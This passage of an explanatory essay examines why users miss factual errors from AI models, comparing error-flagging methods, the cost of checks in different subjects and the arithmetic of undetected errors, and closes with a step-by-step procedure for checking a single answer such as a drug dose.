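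A new model can look better than it is when tested on an older model's errors. If GPT-5.5 Instant made some of the flagged errors by chance, any other model would probably avoid some of them without being better overall. But Sol improved by about as much on the fact-heavy conversations, which OpenAI did not select by user flags, so this effect was probably small.

In September, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the conversations users had flagged for errors, measuring how often its new reply contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did better than Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

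The bigger limitation is that the test relies on users to notice and report errors, and the errors people notice tend to be the obvious ones. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a survey in which 68 percent of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18 percent said they hadn't, and 14 percent weren't sure. Of those who had, 58 percent said they recognised hallucinations mainly by the poor quality of the content. A well-written paragraph with one wrong dose would not stand out in that way.

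The number of flags is roughly the number of errors, multiplied by the share that users notice and the share of those that they report. The figures below are invented and assume that users report one in 20 of the errors they notice.

| Per 10,000 replies | Wrong | Noticed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 500 | 400 (80%) | 20 |
| Medicine | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 10 |

Medicine has twice as many errors but half as many flags. A company that set its priorities by flag counts would focus on the wrong subject. Users can also flag a correct reply because it contradicts a misconception they hold, which adds false reports in subjects where misconceptions are common.

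OpenAI's method reduces part of this problem. A judge model with web access looks for every factual error in the new replies, so it can find errors that the original user missed. But it can't add conversations in which nobody noticed an error. The set of medical, legal and financial questions is useful here because it doesn't depend on user complaints.

### What a check costs

How many errors people catch depends partly on how hard the answers are to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer more to an automated system when its output is harder to verify. This means they are least likely to check an answer when only their own reading would catch an error.

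The times in this table are rough estimates, except the one for research, which comes from the students who graded claims for HalluHard.

| Subject | Check | Time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Run an existing test | Seconds | Faults that the test doesn't cover |
| Programming | Read a package's registry page | A minute or two | Whether the code is safe |
| Research | Compare one claim with its paper | About five minutes | Whether the paper is right |
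| Law | Search for a case by name | A minute | Whether it supports the point |
| Law | Read the ruling and look for later decisions | Ten minutes to an hour | How a court would apply it |
| Medicine | Open the current guideline | Several minutes | Whether it suits this patient |
| Mathematics | Try to find a counterexample | Minutes | Almost everything, if none turns up |
| Mathematics | Referee a full proof | Hours to weeks | Gaps that the referee also misses |

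Programming answers are the quickest to check, but only after someone has written a test that covers the likely faults, such as postcodes that lose their first zero. In law, people can quickly confirm that a case exists, and in mathematics they can quickly look for a counterexample and find none, but it is easy to mistake either check for a complete one.

Checking can also use up the time the model saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool that compares AI-drafted replies with real ones and applied it to drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), the drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing,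 and in some cases could add to a doctor's work. This comparison measures how much a draft would have to change, which only indirectly indicates how long a doctor would spend on it.

### Fewer errors, but more of them undetected

The risk to a user depends on the errors that remain after checking. If a fraction e of answers is wrong and the user misses a fraction m of the wrong ones, undetected errors make up a fraction em of all answers. If the user also accepts every correct answer, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong is em/(1 − e + em).

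In a historical example, Kabir and colleagues found that 52 percent of answers were wrong and that 12 programmers overlooked 39 percent of the wrong answers they judged. If the answers they judged were typical of the full set, about 20 of every 100 answers would be both wrong and undetected, and about 30 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong.

The next table uses invented figures to show how the order of subjects can reverse.

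| Subject and check | Wrong, per 100 answers | Share missed | Undetected, per 100 answers | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with tests | 20 | 10% | 2 | 2.4% |
| Law, checking only that cases exist | 15 | 40% | 6 | 6.6% |
| Proofs, read once | 10 | 80% | 8 | 8.2% |

Programming has twice as many errors as mathematics here, but a quarter as many go undetected. Programming would rank last on a benchmark of error rates, even though a programmer who runs tests could rely on the accepted answers more than a reader of proofs could.

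A more accurate model doesn't necessarily leave fewer undetected errors. Suppose a model writes 20 wrong programs per 100, and tests reject 18 of them. A new version writes only 12 wrong programs, but the eight it now gets right are all ones the tests would have rejected. The user still accepts two wrong programs, and the share of wrong programs that go undetected rises from 10 to 17 percent because the remaining errors are harder to find on average.

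People may also check less as a model improves. If errors in programming fell from 20 to 10 per 100, but the programmer, reassured, ran fewer tests and missed 30 percent of the errors instead of 10 percent, three errors would get through instead of two. The mammogram experiment shows how heavily people can rely on suggestions after a run of correct ones, although it had no comparison group without that run.

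### A procedure for one answer

The steps below suit a person who has one answer and limited time. Suppose a model has told a nurse the maximum daily dose of a drug for patients with poor kidney function.

1. Judge how niche the question is. The standard dose of a common drug appears in thousands of documents, but the adjusted dose for kidney disease appears in fewer, and the dose for a rare combination of conditions perhaps in one. The evidence that errors increase with rarity is good. Estimating rarity by intuition is common sense, and a quick search is safer.

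2. Ignore how convincing the answer sounds. Steyvers and colleagues' results support this directly for length, and the programmers' own explanations support it for tone. An expression of doubt from the model is still a reason to check, but the lack of one is not a reason to skip checking.

3. List the parts that could be wrong before rereading the answer. For the dose, these are the drug, the number, the unit, the interval and the degree of kidney disease. The experts who found more hallucinations with a checklist provide some evidence for this step. A reminder that the model makes mistakes may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples, and those who received such a warning were less likely to adopt an AI's bias. That task was artificial, and the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice despite 20 hours of training, so a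 warning can't replace a check.

4. Pick the cheapest check that would come out differently if the answer were wrong. For the dose, that is the drug's current official prescribing information. For code it is usually a test on realistic data, for a legal claim the text of the ruling, and for a theorem an attempt at a counterexample, followed by a comparison of each cited theorem's conditions with the proof. Earlier sections give evidence that the weaker checks fail, such as confirming only that a source exists. Starting with the cheapest is common sense.

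5. Compare the cost of the check with the cost of an error. A check is worth making if the chance that the answer is wrong, times the share of errors the check catches, times the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose that a legal citation has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, reading the ruling catches nine errors in ten, and correcting a filed brief takes 20 hours. Reading saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 20, or 1.8 hours on average, so half an hour of reading is worthwhile. In private notes, where an error might cost one hour, it saves only about five minutes. This is arithmetic, but the probabilities are usually guesses.

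6. Call in an expert if no affordable check is decisive, if an error could do serious or permanent harm, or if you can't say what a wrong answer would look like. The nurse should ask a pharmacist if the patient takes other drugs that the prescribing information doesn't cover. There is some evidence for this step, since participants without specialist knowledge did worse than the model when they overruled it, and the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others.

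7. Give the expert the question first and the model's answer afterwards. Even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions, so a pharmacist who works out the dose independently is less likely to repeat the model's mistake. This order is a common-sense precaution that those experiments suggest but did not test.
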